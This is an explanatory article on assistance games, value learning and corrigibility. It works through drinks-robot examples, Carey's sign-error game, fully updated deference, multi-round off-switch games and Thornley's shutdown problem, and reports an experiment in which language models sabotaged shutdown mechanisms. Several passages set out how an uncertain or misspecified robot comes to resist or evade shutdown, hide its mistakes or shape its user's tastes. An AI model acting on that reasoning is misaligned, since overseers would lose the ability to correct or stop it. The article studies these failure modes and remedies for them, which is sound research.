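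With two questions, REVOIR did about as well as an assistant that asked 22, and with examples it did better. The stopping rule can't explain all of this, because the version that guessed whole sets of preferences used the same rule and asked as many questions, yet did no better than an ordinary reasoning agent. Most of the improvement without examples came from keeping a separate probability for each preference, which let REVOIR ask about particular gaps in what it knew.

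It is also unclear whether two questions were enough. The researchers set the penalty for asking so low that a question was worthwhile if it would satisfy even 0.05 percentage points more of the user's preferences. REVOIR still stopped after about two questions, well short of the 65.5% it might have reached. Perhaps no useful questions remained, or perhaps several more would have helped together but not individually. REVOIR could miss such a combination because it evaluates only one question ahead, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues list among its limitations.

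### More reasoning, fewer questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran an ordinary reasoning agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort, and it generally asked fewer questions as the effort increased. Above the "low" setting it asked very few, and its scores rose only slightly and unevenly. The extra reasoning seemed to go into improving the answer to whichever meaning the model had assumed. REVOIR gave more correct answers using the same model without extra reasoning, which suggests that the ordinary agent stopped asking too early.

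The pattern was less clear in two other models. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 asked very little with any method, and with most methods it practically stopped asking once the user could correct it. This may be sensible, since corrections make questions less valuable. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did better when it reasoned a little and answered at once than with any method that asked questions, because it covered many meanings in one reply. Asked about Santa, it listed the actors from four versions of the film. Like the tray with both drinks, such a reply leaves little reason to ask. But the scoring did not penalise long answers, so it ignored the user's effort in reading the list. None of the models in these tests was its maker's most capable, and stronger ones may behave differently.

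Language models simulated the users in both tests. To check the simulation, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked nine people to read logged conversations and judge whether the final answer would have satisfied them. Their judgments matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 cases, but they would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected. Real users might therefore make fewer corrections than simulated ones, which would make the drawbacks of acting first smaller than they appeared in these tests.

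The researchers also made the simulated user inattentive, so that it sometimes gave replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR did not account for such replies, but it kept its lead in most comparisons even when they were frequent, while the ordinary reasoning agents gave noticeably worse answers. Such replies contain almost no information about what the user wants, so the test shows that REVOIR can cope with wasted questions, but not what happens when users' answers are misleading.

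## What happens when the machine's model of the human is wrong?

Suppose the drinks robot's user likes cocoa best, and every morning she orders a drink from a kitchen that has coffee, tea and cocoa. The robot's designers assumed that she must prefer either coffee or tea, so the robot starts with a 70% probability that she prefers coffee, 30% that she prefers tea, and zero that she prefers cocoa. Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it by a likelihood, so the probability for cocoa stays at zero whatever she does.

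The robot can still become very sure of something false. Suppose cocoa is worth 1 to her, tea 0.5 and coffee 0, with β = 0.5. In a typical month she orders cocoa on 20 mornings, tea on 7 and coffee on 3. In the robot's model, coffee drinkers and tea drinkers both order cocoa by mistake 11% of the time, so a cocoa order has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the robot learns nothing from it. Each tea order multiplies the odds on tea by 7.4, and each coffee order divides them by the same factor. She has ordered tea four more times than coffee, so the odds on tea rise from 3:7 to about 1,280:1, and the robot is 99.9% sure that she wants tea.

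The robot also concludes that it has almost nothing left to learn. It calculates that knowing θ exactly would gain her 0.0008 a morning, and that observing her next order is worth nothing, because only a run of coffee orders could change what it pours. In fact it brings her tea, worth 0.5, when it could bring her cocoa, worth 1, so learning the truth would gain her 0.5 a morning, over 600 times the robot's estimate. A robot calculates the value of information from its own belief, so if the belief leaves out the truth, the calculation also leaves out the benefit of finding it.

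A robot that has misjudged a person's taste because its model of her is wrong can't tell that it hasn't learned her taste correctly. A robot with a correct model obeys her less over time because it learns what she wants. The mistaken robot also follows only the orders it agrees with, but it does so based on a wrong idea of what she wants.

A wrong model can make the machine too confident or too unsure about what the human wants. In Freedman and colleagues' simulations, the robot tended to become too confident when it overlooked some of the human's options but not the best one. It tended to be too unsure when it considered all her options plus some she didn't have.

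### A sign error and a shutdown button

The robot can ignore the human even when it considers every possible value of θ and weights them correctly. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which the mistake is in the formula that turns θ into reward. The robot can take a safe path worth 1 or a risky path worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky path is worth either 2 or −50. The human knows θ and recommends a path, but the robot chooses which one to take.

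There is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. The faulty robot believes the risky path is worth 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54, and it doesn't suspect an error. If she plays as well as possible, the results are:

| | Correct formula (90%) | Sign error (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 2 | 2 |
| θ = 1 | 1 | −50 |

The disaster happens in 5% of cases, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. Nothing in the game is worth more than 2, so the other 95% of cases can't make up for it, and even her best strategy averages −1.05. She can't steer the faulty robot away from the risky path, because she can only make recommendations and the robot prefers that path under both values of θ. It is as unsure of θ as the correct robot, but knowing θ wouldn't change its decision.

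Suppose she can also order the robot to shut down, for a reward of 0, once it has started on the risky path. The faulty robot thinks shutting down is never the best action, so it treats her order as one of her rare slips. A slip is equally likely under either θ, so the robot learns nothing from the order, just as the drinks robot learned nothing from a request for cocoa. It therefore carries on, and the average reward is still negative.

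Hard-coding the robot to obey a shutdown order fixes this. She can recommend the safe path and shut the robot down if it takes the risky one, which yields 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. If she instead lets the robot take the risky path whenever it is harmless, she gets 1.45. This is 2.5 more than without the override, because the override prevents the disaster and changes nothing else.

The override works only if the robot passes through a state where the button is connected. If a detour avoids this state, the faulty robot takes it because she might order a shutdown by mistake, and the loss of 2.5 returns.

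Carey considers two ways of changing the robot's reward to prevent the detour. A large reward for shutting down makes the correct robot shut itself down too, so the game yields nothing. A subtler method, Stuart Armstrong's "utility indifference", gives the robot a reward for shutting down that exactly equals what it would have expected from continuing. The robot then has no reason to resist at the button, but a trivial advantage can decide whether it reaches the button at all. If the detour slightly reduces its reward, the robot goes past the button. If it can use the button's parts for something else, it takes the detour.

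The average is negative because of the numbers chosen. With a 1% chance of a sign error, her best play would average about 1.25 without any override. But the faulty robot disregards her orders however likely the error was. The example doesn't contradict the off-switch theorems, because they assume that the robot has the correct reward function and prior. Carey argues that a shutdown button is for when such assumptions have failed. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still cites the result as a limit on the off-switch argument.

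Carey would prefer a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even if the rest of the program contains serious mistakes. The hard part is ensuring that the robot has no incentive to remove or avoid the module, and Carey leaves open how to do that. *New paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supported the work, likewise says that a machine that learns its goal needs further lines of defence.

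### Missing features and extra ones

A less dramatic error is for the model to leave out something the human cares about. Milli and colleagues tested this in their simulations of obedience, using robots whose models were missing some of the relevant features. They also tested robots whose models included extra features that didn't matter.

Robots with missing features obeyed less than they would have with the correct model, and they could earn less than a robot that simply followed orders. Those with extra features obeyed more, and eventually reached the maximum advantage over blind obedience. For example, a robot that doesn't know about spills will regard an order to take the longer, flatter route as a mistake. A robot that considers both spills and the colour of the floor has one more possible explanation for the order, but it can learn from later orders that colour is irrelevant. Milli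 and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards too many features.

They also found a way for a robot to check whether it is missing any. Their robot uses the maximum-likelihood estimate, the θ that makes her orders most probable, and ignores its prior. After a single order, that estimate is a θ for which the order was the best choice, so the robot obeys. The exception is an order that no θ could make best, such as a request for medium-strength coffee when every θ the robot considers favours either the strongest or the weakest. If such orders should be rare, a robot that would often disobey a first order probably has the wrong features. (A maximum-likelihood robot is also unaffected by an error in β. The wrong β stretches or shrinks its estimate of θ, but the same action still comes out best.)

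In the test, the robot obeys its first ten orders. For each one, it also works out what it would have done if that had been the only order it had ever received. If it would have disobeyed more than a small fraction of them, it obeys every order from then on. Otherwise it starts using its own judgment. In the simulations, robots with missing features earned more reward with this test than without it, and robots with no missing features did as well with it as without it.

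It would work on the cocoa drinker. Cocoa isn't the best drink under either of the robot's hypotheses, so the robot would have disobeyed about seven of her first ten orders. If it obeys from then on, it earns her 0.79 a morning, compared with 0.5 from the robot that is sure she wants tea.

However, ten orders are too few to catch a subtler omission. If missing features would make the robot disobey 5% of first orders, it has a 60% chance of obeying all ten. The test also assumes that the robot uses the maximum-likelihood estimate. A robot that uses its prior may have good reason to disobey a first order, so its disobedience is not a clear sign that features are missing.

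Carey points out a more basic gap in the test for errors. Suppose the robot can't tell a good action from a bad one and records both under the same name. The human orders the good action every time, and the robot passes the test because it predicts her orders perfectly. It then performs the bad action every time. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will ignore every order to stop, despite having passed the test.

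### Learning less from what the robot can't explain

Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should fall back on a safe default if it sees the human do something to which it had assigned zero probability. But a robot that models her as noisily rational gives every action some probability, so she would never trigger the fallback. The robot can always treat her behaviour as a mistake, as the drinks robot did with 20 orders for cocoa.

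Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) use this in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. Their robot infers the noise level together with θ instead of assuming a fixed level. If some θ explains what she does, the robot infers that θ and a low noise level. If none does, her behaviour looks random under every θ, so the robot infers a high noise level and its belief about θ barely changes.

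Suppose the drinks robot allows for two noise levels, β = 0.5 and one so high that she orders at random. Her month of orders is about 600 million times more likely if she orders at random than if she prefers tea and β = 0.5. The robot therefore concludes that her orders carry no information about θ, and it goes back to being 70% sure that she prefers coffee.

This robot has avoided false confidence, but what should it do next? Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot sharing a task with someone could stop and ask for clarification, while one that is mostly working alone could ignore the correction and carry on. The choice matters a great deal here:

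| What the robot does | Average reward per morning |
|---|---|
| Trusts its model and brings tea | 0.5 |
| Ignores her orders and brings coffee | 0 |
| Does what she says | 0.79 |
| Knows that she wants cocoa | 1 |

If the robot ignores what it can't explain, it keeps its original plan, which in this case would give her the worst drink. Learning less is safe only if the robot's default behaviour is acceptable.

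Bobu and colleagues tested their idea on a robot arm carrying a cup while a person pushed it to correct its path. The robot compares her push, u, with the gentlest push, u*, that would have changed the features it knows about by the same amount. It estimates her noise level as

2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) / k

where λ is the weight she places on effort and k is the number of independent directions in which she can push. For example, suppose the robot knows only about the cup's height and she twists the cup upright, lowering it a little in the process. She could have lowered it with much less effort, so she was probably trying to do something else. The robot then changes θ only in proportion to the probability that it has understood the push.

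Twelve people corrected the robot arm in four tasks, two of which involved a feature missing from the robot's model. In those two, the robot that estimated the noise level ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour than one with a fixed noise level. In the other two there was no significant difference. Participants reported less unwanted learning with the robot that estimated the noise level, but they were no more likely to say that it understood what they wanted or did the task their way. A robot that disregards a push meant to correct the cup's angle avoids learning something false about the cup's height, but it still doesn't learn that the angle matters.

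The method can also miss the problem. In another experiment, people guided the arm to keep the cup away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for this. From one starting position, some of their paths also happened to keep clear of a laptop. The robot did have a feature for the laptop, so after one of these paths it became confident that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Bobu and colleagues consider this a fundamental difficulty, because the more hypotheses a robot has, the more likely it is that a wrong one fits. Only more varied behaviour can rule the wrong one out. Their robot also can't tell whether it has left out a preference or has the wrong model of how people make choices.

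### Adding more hypotheses

If the drinks robot had given cocoa a probability of even 1%, three orders for cocoa in a row would have raised it to 80%. But nobody can list everything a person might want, and a robot that tried would need far more computation and data.

Recent systems use a language model to add possible goals to the list as they go. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) studies assistance games in which nobody has fixed the goals in advance. After each round of conversation, a language model proposes new goals, and the assistant drops those that have become unlikely and ranks the rest. The assistant can add cocoa after a user mentions it, which the drinks robot could not do. It still depends on the language model to propose the right goal.

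*MindZero* (2026) trains a model to infer a person's goal while helping them reach it. The training rewards the model for keeping several hypotheses open and penalises settling on one too early. Without that penalty, the time the assistant saved fell by 13.9%, and with only one hypothesis at a time it fell by 8.8%. The model also has to check that each proposed goal is reasonable, because a goal that includes every item in the house would explain almost anything a person picks up.

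Sometimes the feature is already on the list, but she neglected it in her demonstrations. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, detect this from how much each feature varies between demonstrations. If she always keeps the cup upright but passes the laptop at many different distances, she is probably not paying attention to the laptop. She may not care about it, or she may have too much else to think about, so the robot names the feature and asks for new demonstrations.

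In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, the learned reward function's score rose by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the robot named the feature in its request for more demonstrations, and fell by 0.018 when it asked without naming the feature. Most of the benefit seems to come from using what the person was attending to when weighting the new demonstrations. When the researchers applied the same weighting to every condition, the differences were no longer significant.

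The robot in this study always identified the right feature, and the method assumes that the list of features is complete. In simulations from Merker and colleagues' later work on comparison questions, a robot that mistook a well-taught feature for a neglected one discarded good information and performed worse at first, until the person's answers replaced it.

### How accurate does the model have to be?

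A robot can also be uncertain about how people choose, and consider several noise levels or biases instead of assuming one. But as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, it still needs some assumptions about how people's choices relate to their wishes, and those will never be exactly right.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask how much harm a small error in the human model can do. They first show that, when actions are continuous, they can always construct a human who behaves almost exactly as the robot expects but whose θ is so far from the robot's estimate that the squared error is more than half the largest possible. The construction is contrived, however, because it changes her behaviour only at the precise actions the robot happened to observe.

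They also prove a more hopeful result for people whose choices respond smoothly to their preferences:

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL( her true behaviour ‖ the robot's model of it )

The constant c measures how sharply the probability of what she did falls as θ moves away from the value that explains it best. The condition rules out, for example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla but switches to vanilla when chocolate gets even better. When the condition holds, halving the error in the model halves the maximum error in θ. In experiments with grid worlds and a moon-landing game, which included data from real people, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward.

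This result wouldn't help the cocoa drinker, because it assumes that the true θ is among those the robot considers and that enough data would identify it. It also limits only the error in θ, and Hong and colleagues point out that a small error can cause a large loss in some environments.

A planner that searches hard for high-scoring actions can have the same effect. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) studied robots that generate many possible movements, score them with a reward model trained on preference labels, and favour the highest-scoring ones. Searching harder reduced the true reward by up to 76%, even though the reward model correctly predicted 75% to 97% of the preferences it hadn't seen in training. When people supplied the labels, a robot that was supposed to open a drawer failed in all 20 runs, although the copied policy its search started from had succeeded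 in 10 out of 10.

The safest remedy tested makes the planner stay closer to the copied policy when the reward model's errors vary more across the movements the planner is considering. A person has to rank 100 pairs of movements to calibrate this remedy. On the drawer task and a plate-sliding task, the planner earned 86% to 94% of the copied policy's reward, so it did somewhat worse than a robot that ignored the learned reward and just followed the copied policy.

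## Does the end of learning defeat the case for uncertain machines, and can the incentive be kept alive?

A robot with the wrong model of its user would do much less harm if she could always switch it off and have someone repair it. Researchers call a machine corrigible if it cooperates when people try to correct it or shut it down. The off-switch game raised the hope that uncertainty about θ would make a robot corrigible, because the robot would value the user's decision for what it reveals about θ. But a robot that values her decision only as information doesn't need it if the same information is available another way.

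### The sixth option

The best-known version of this objection is *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment. It describes a robot that assigns equal probability to three reward functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃. No single outcome is close to the best under all three. The robot believes that people know which function is right and would pursue it fairly well if left to themselves.

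The robot has started to act on U₁ when it sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button. It concludes that U₁ is wrong, which leaves U₂ and U₃ at 50% each. It could carry on with U₁, switch to U₂, switch to U₃, maximise the average of U₂ and U₃, or let the programmers shut it down. Of these five options, shutting down is best when

½U₂(u) + ½U₃(u) < ½U₂(v₂) + ½U₃(v₃)

Here u is the outcome the robot would reach by maximising the average, and v₂ and v₃ are the outcomes people would reach by themselves if U₂ or U₃ were right.

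Suppose the drinks robot thinks that its user wants coffee, tea or cocoa. It is making coffee when she reaches for the switch, so it rules out coffee. The right drink from the robot is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. If she switches it off, she will make her own drink, which is worth 0.7 because she is clumsier. A guess between tea and cocoa is worth 0.5 on average, so the robot should let her switch it off even though it makes better drinks than she does.

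This case becomes stronger as the number of possibilities grows. With ten drinks still possible, a guess would be worth 0.1, and the robot should give way to anyone whose own drink was worth more than that. A good compromise weakens the case. If the robot could bring a tray with both tea and cocoa, worth 0.9 whichever the person wanted, it would do that instead of shutting down.

Arbital then adds a sixth option: avoid the shutdown, find out which reward function is right, and maximise that one. If asking her lowers the reward by 0.05 and she answers correctly, this option is worth 0.95, compared with 0.7 for letting her switch the robot off. The robot's uncertainty therefore gives it a reason to question her without giving it a reason to obey her.

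In this example she is better off if the robot stays on, because one of its hypotheses is true. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the dangerous case with a machine that is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour, but doesn't know the colour. When people try to shut it down, it asks them which colour they like, learns that it's red, kills everyone and makes red paperclips. The machine was uncertain and the answer was valuable to it, but it had no way to learn that people don't want paperclips.

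### Why a future update matters now

The robot doesn't have to finish learning before the problem starts. Suppose it can't ask its user anything and has to watch her for n mornings, during which its guesses are worth 0.5 each. After that it always makes the right drink. Over 100 mornings, staying on is worth

0.5n + (100 − n)

and letting her make her own drinks is worth 70. Staying on is better whenever n is less than 60. On the first morning the robot is completely unsure between tea and cocoa, and its guess is worth less than the drink she would make herself, but it already has a reason to disable the switch.

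Arbital also argues, more generally, that a rational agent can't predict which way its beliefs will move. So if we can predict that the robot will want to stay on after seeing all the evidence, a sufficiently capable robot can predict it too, and will behave as if it had already updated. This applies only to decisions the robot can predict. It can't predict whether the evidence will favour tea or cocoa, so it can't choose the drink in advance. But it would want to stay on in either case, so it can already decide to stay on.

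The same reasoning applies to repairs. If the programmers want to change the robot's prior, or the rule it uses to learn from people, the robot can foresee that the new version would end up with a different reward function. That outcome is usually worse by the robot's current standards, so it has a reason to resist.

### Can the robot be kept from learning?

Making the robot believe that it can't learn θ from what people do wouldn't prevent this, Arbital argues, because the robot would then have no reason to defer to them. It defers only because it believes that the human would act differently if she wanted tea than if she wanted cocoa, and in that case it can learn which she wants by watching her. If she would do the same thing either way, such as fetching a tray with both drinks, the robot could fetch the tray itself, and probably do it better. If nothing people do is related to θ, the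 robot acts on its average reward function as if it were certain.

The dilemma leaves out the case where a person knows what she wants and can act on it, but the robot can't reliably tell what it is. Suppose the robot's microphone garbles some words, so that it hears "tea" or "cocoa" correctly only 65% of the time, and repeating the question produces the same error. After hearing her answer, the robot can get 0.65 by acting on it or 0.7 by letting her switch it off, so it still defers even though it has learned all it can. Its incentive to defer depends on whether she can do more with her knowledge than the robot could do with what it can learn.

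A very capable robot would probably find a way around the microphone, for instance by reading her shopping lists. This is why Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn about other sources of information. They also point out that a robot that knew θ exactly could still need an off switch, because the human may know some fact about the world that it doesn't, such as that the kettle is cracked. But the robot might be able to find that out too without giving up control.

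Arbital suggests that the robot would still defer after all this only if it believed that its own reasoning would lead it to the wrong answer however carefully it corrected itself, that people would do better, and that their reaching for the button was a sign of this. But a robot that recognises evidence of a mistake will normally use it to fix the mistake, and then trust the result. Arbital compares the belief the robot would need to a puzzle called Death in Damascus, in which Death, who predicts people's choices very well, tells a man that he will die in whichever of two cities he goes to. Some decision theories can represent the man's situation, but it isn't clear that any of them offers reasoning that would make a robot corrigible.

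### A hundred rounds instead of one

The original off-switch game has only one round, so the robot gives up no later opportunities by shutting down. Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave extended the game to 100 rounds. In their example, the robot can take two actions, one worth −1 each time and the other +1. The robot proposes the bad action first, and the human orders it to shut down.

In a single round the robot would obey, since 0 is better than −1. With 99 rounds left, it does better to drop the bad action, stay on and propose the other one. She approves, and the total reward is 99. The robot learned from her order that its first proposal was bad, but learned nothing about the second. Even if it thought the second action had only a 1% chance of being worth +1, staying on to ask would have an expected value of 0.99.

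Freedman and Gleave's simple repair is to let the human answer "wait" as well as "go ahead" and "shut down". "Wait" rejects the proposal but leaves the robot on. A rational human will say it if another action is worth trying, so "shut down" now means that no action is worth trying. A robot told to shut down therefore has nothing to gain by disobeying.

The repair works only if she never says the wrong word. Suppose the second action is equally likely to be good or bad, and that when it is good, she says "shut down" instead of "wait" 1% of the time. After a shutdown order, the robot gives the second action about a 1% chance of being good. Over 99 rounds, that makes staying on worth about 0.98, while obeying is worth 0. Such a small error rate can make staying on the better choice because, without errors, obeying and idling are worth exactly the same.

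Freedman and Gleave expect people to make more mistakes in judging a robot's plans as the plans get longer. If the robot asks only about small, simple steps, people will judge them more reliably, but it will have to ask far more often. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks, before picking up each mug, whether it should shut down. A robot that takes its user's time into account will skip many of these questions, which would make it incorrigible under some definitions.

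Freedman and Gleave also found that the disobedient robots in their examples generally paused or asked for more information, and were unlikely to carry out the action the human had just rejected. They suggest that corrigibility may be a matter of degree and may fail gracefully. But these robots had a correct model of the human, whereas the faulty robot in Carey's game continued the course of action the human was trying to stop.

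### Is the prior to blame?

Ivan Vendrov, an AI researcher, argued that fully updated deference is a weak objection to uncertain machines. In Arbital's example, the true reward function isn't among the three that the robot considers. Vendrov adds it and asks whether the robot is right that shutting down would be worse for people. If it is right, people lose nothing when it stays on, like the user who gets a drink worth 0.95 instead of 0.7. If it is wrong, the robot has made a mistake, and more capable machines should make fewer mistakes. Vendrov concludes that one real fault is a prior that leaves out the true reward function. The other is competition, which may favour machines that get things done over machines with accurate beliefs.

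Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, answered that many people wanted corrigibility as protection against that fault. They don't expect anyone to write down a prior and a learning rule that would arrive at human values, even with unlimited data. If we assume a good prior, we rule out the situation the off switch was meant for.

Suppose the user reaches for the switch because the kettle is waking the baby, and the robot's prior assigns zero probability to her wanting silence. The robot asks whether she would like tea or cocoa. When she says "neither", it treats the answer as a slip and boils the water. A more intelligent robot with the same prior would be better at working out which drink she prefers, but it would still rule out silence. Vendrov expects capable machines to make fewer mistakes, and this holds for mistakes about facts, but not for a mistake in the robot's definition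 of what it should learn.

Vendrov agreed with most of this and thought the remaining disagreement was mainly about which argument to teach people first. Christiano accepted that uncertainty could be useful if the end of learning is a long way off, or if research on human decision-making can keep pace with AI. Vendrov had proposed giving some probability to every possible computer program, so that the truth would be among the hypotheses. But the machine would still need an assumption about how likely a person is to reach for the switch if a given program describes her values, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot supply that assumption.

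Stuart Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose research institute MIRI had pressed the objection, debated it in Astral Codex Ten. Russell said that a machine could become certain of a terrible reward function only if its designers had given every better one a probability of zero, which they should never do. He also pointed out that "stay on and keep observing" is itself an action the machine could propose. There is no problem if staying on is certain to be harmless, but if the machine might be using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, it has a reason to ask.

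Yudkowsky replied that the machine can stop learning while it is still uncertain. It stops investigating when more evidence isn't worth the effort of gathering, and then maximises the average of the remaining reward functions. If that average is far from what people value, the result could be disastrous, and because the machine can foresee that point, it will protect itself in advance. A perfect learning rule would produce a machine that does what people want, but they still couldn't switch it off. If the designers had left out a line of code, the machine wouldn't let them add it.

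Russell and *Astral Codex Ten* also differed over small errors. Russell considered a machine whose prior leaves out the true reward function but includes one so close that maximising it gives people 99.9% of what they could have had. That is probably far more than they could achieve unaided. *Astral Codex Ten* had claimed that the objection applies even to a reward function that is only 0.1% different from the true one. Both can be right because they measure error in different ways. Russell's figure limits how much people lose when the machine maximises the wrong function. A 0.1% difference between the functions themselves may not limit that loss, because two functions can agree about nearly every outcome and differ greatly about the few that a powerful planner would seek out, as the drawer-opening robot showed on a small scale. *Astral Codex Ten* concludes that the dispute depends on whether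 a machine's model of people can end up wrong in a way that nobody can correct.

Rohin Shah, in a comment on Michael Cohen's forum post, didn't find the fully updated deference objection very compelling either, but was no more optimistic about uncertainty. Shah objected that it is hard to build a prior sure to include the truth, and hard to interpret behaviour correctly as evidence. If both problems vanished, a machine that maximised expected reward would be fine even though it would prevent people from shutting it down, making it "aligned but not corrigible". Cohen wasn't convinced that interpreting behaviour was prohibitively hard. Shah's position makes sense for people who know that both problems have been solved, but anyone who doesn't know this has a reason to want an off switch that works whether or not they have been.

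### Making the robot less sure than it should be

If deference fades as a robot becomes more certain, its designers could deliberately keep it uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out what would be lost by doing this, using a model in which a designer programs a robot for a customer nobody has met yet. The designer knows how much the value of the robot's action varies between customers, and the robot will get one noisy reading of the action's value to this customer. The designer can keep the robot more uncertain by making it believe the reading is noisier than it is.

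They found that the average reward is highest when the robot is exactly as uncertain as the evidence justifies. If it is more uncertain than that, the reward falls as it defers more, and falls more steeply when the robot has more actions to choose from.

The earlier table for an action with an expected value of 1 shows how large the loss can be when the robot's correct uncertainty is 0.5. If the human is slightly noisy, the robot should act, because deferring would lose her 0.10. If the designer sets the robot's uncertainty to 2, it will defer and she will take that loss. If the human is very noisy, the designer has to set the uncertainty above 3.2 to make the robot defer, and she will lose 0.44.

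Even a human who never errs can lose if the robot has to choose what to propose. The original drinks robot is 70% sure she wants coffee and hears her say the right word 90% of the time. It proposes whatever it hears, so she gets the right drink 90% of the time. If the designer makes it treat her words as only 60% accurate, it gives tea a probability of just 39% after hearing "tea", so it proposes coffee every time. Refusing the coffee doesn't make the robot offer tea, so her average reward falls to 0.7, the same as if the robot had ignored her words.

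Exaggerated noise doesn't stop the robot from learning either, but the robot needs more than five times as many words to become equally confident. To keep it uncertain forever, the designer would have to make it ignore evidence forever, which would also make the loss of reward permanent.

### A person whose tastes keep changing

Learning also never ends if what the user wants keeps changing. Suppose that every night there is a 5% chance that her favourite drink changes from coffee to tea or back again. If the robot knows on Monday that she wants coffee, its confidence falls to 95% on Tuesday, 90.5% on Wednesday and 86.5% on Thursday. A word from her that is 90% accurate is worth nothing on Tuesday or Wednesday, but about 0.04 on Thursday. Each night adds up to 0.29 bits of new uncertainty, so the total amount to learn has no limit and the robot will always eventually have a reason to listen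 again.

The robot may still refuse to let her switch it off. If it can find out each morning which drink she wants and make it, staying on is worth more than the 0.7 she could get from her own drink. Her changing tastes give it a reason to keep watching her, and it has to stay on to do that.

The calculation also assumes that her tastes change at this rate. If they are stable, the robot will wrongly discount what it learned last month and bother her with unnecessary questions, which is another form of inflated uncertainty. If they change in a way the designers didn't foresee, she may come to prefer a drink that isn't on the robot's list. How a machine should keep updating its beliefs when the set of possible situations can itself change is an open problem, according to Benavoli and colleagues.

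Another danger arises if the robot can influence her tastes. Suppose it is rewarded according to what she wants by the end of the year, and the coffee machine is unreliable. It could then earn more reward by gradually turning her into a tea drinker than by serving her well as a coffee drinker.

### Comparisons that have no answer

No amount of evidence can settle which of two options is better if neither is. If the user prefers coffee for its taste and tea for her sleep, and has no fixed way of trading taste against sleep, a robot that has learned everything about her preferences still can't determine which drink is better for her.

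The theorems of Benavoli and colleagues only partly support treating this as a reason to defer that would remain after learning ends. When one option is better on every measure, a robot that is certain of her preferences still won't defer to someone who makes mistakes. When neither option is better on every measure, Benavoli and colleagues say the robot remains undecided and takes no action. This allows her to decide, but it doesn't make the robot prefer that she does. They also expect robots to defer more often because several measures of value are harder to learn than one, but this effect would shrink as the robot learned.

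The remedy works only if nobody combines the measures into one score. If a designer weights taste at 0.6 and sleep at 0.4, the robot can rank everything again and has no more reason to defer than before. But if the measures stay separate, the robot will often be unable to choose.

It can also be useful for the robot's own preferences to be incomplete. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved three theorems on why it is hard to build a competent agent that won't interfere with its shutdown button. Under conditions that seem innocuous, agents will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, even when they have to sacrifice something to do so. Roughly, an agent that cares enough about outcomes to be useful will usually care whether someone presses the button.

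Thornley proposes a solution in a separate essay with the same main title, *The shutdown problem*. The agent should have preferences only between courses of events in which it shuts down at the same time. The drinks robot would prefer serving good coffee until noon to serving bad coffee until noon. But it would have no preference between running until noon and running until evening, so it wouldn't give up anything to postpone its shutdown, even to finish learning. Thornley argues that training agents to have such preferences would largely avoid the difficulties of training them to want exactly what people want. The theorems don't settle whether it would, because that depends on how training works in practice.

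### An order that no number of drinks can outweigh

Designers can also stop relying on the value of information and rank obedience above everything else. Benavoli and colleagues motivate this approach with a 2025 experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave language models a series of tasks and warned them that starting the next task would lead to their being shut down. Several leading models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. Most models resisted shutdown more when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence over a user's messages.

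Suppose a robot gets a bonus of 10 for obeying an order to shut down, and every drink it serves is worth 1. It will obey if disobeying would let it serve nine more drinks, but not if it could serve eleven. A long enough list of tasks will outweigh any finite bonus. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because infinity plus a good drink is no more than infinity plus a bad one, so the robot can no longer choose between drinks.

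Benavoli and colleagues solve this by giving each option two scores and comparing the second only if the first is tied. The first records whether the robot followed the human's order to shut down or keep running, and the second how well it did its task. Such utilities are called non-Archimedean, because no number of small gains on the second score can add up to a gain on the first. They prove that a robot with these scores never blocks a shutdown she has ordered, never causes one she hasn't, and otherwise tries to do its task well. This holds however certain the robot is about θ, so it will obey even after it has learned everything about her taste in drinks.

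They advise designers to build in the first score instead of having the robot learn it from people's choices. If the data don't record her order, the robot will learn to favour whichever option people chose more often, shutting down or staying on, regardless of what she orders.

The proof assumes that she gives the order without error and that the robot can carry it out with certainty. Benavoli and colleagues think shutdown is suited to being ranked above other goals because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for the consequences, as when a pilot is ready to take over from an autopilot. Vaguer rules are harder to rank first. Every drive carries some risk of killing someone, so a robot whose first rule was never to kill might refuse to drive out for coffee. Shutdown would cause similar trouble if the robot were unsure that the switch would work. If inspecting the switch all day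 raised the chance of it working by one in a million, a robot that ranked expected obedience first would do so and never make a drink.

The proof also treats her order as fixed. The robot gets the same first score for obeying either order, so it prefers whichever order gives it the higher second score. A robot that could serve more drinks by staying on would therefore have a reason to stop her from wanting to switch it off, for example by hiding its mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge a related gap, raised by Thornley: an agent that plans ahead may accept a loss now so it can manipulate the button later.

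### Ranking deference with finite weights

Nayebi proposes five goals, with deference first and the task last, that cover more of these cases. The robot adds up its scores on all five, with deference weighted heavily enough to outweigh the other four. In a single round, the weights can be finite because every score has a limit.

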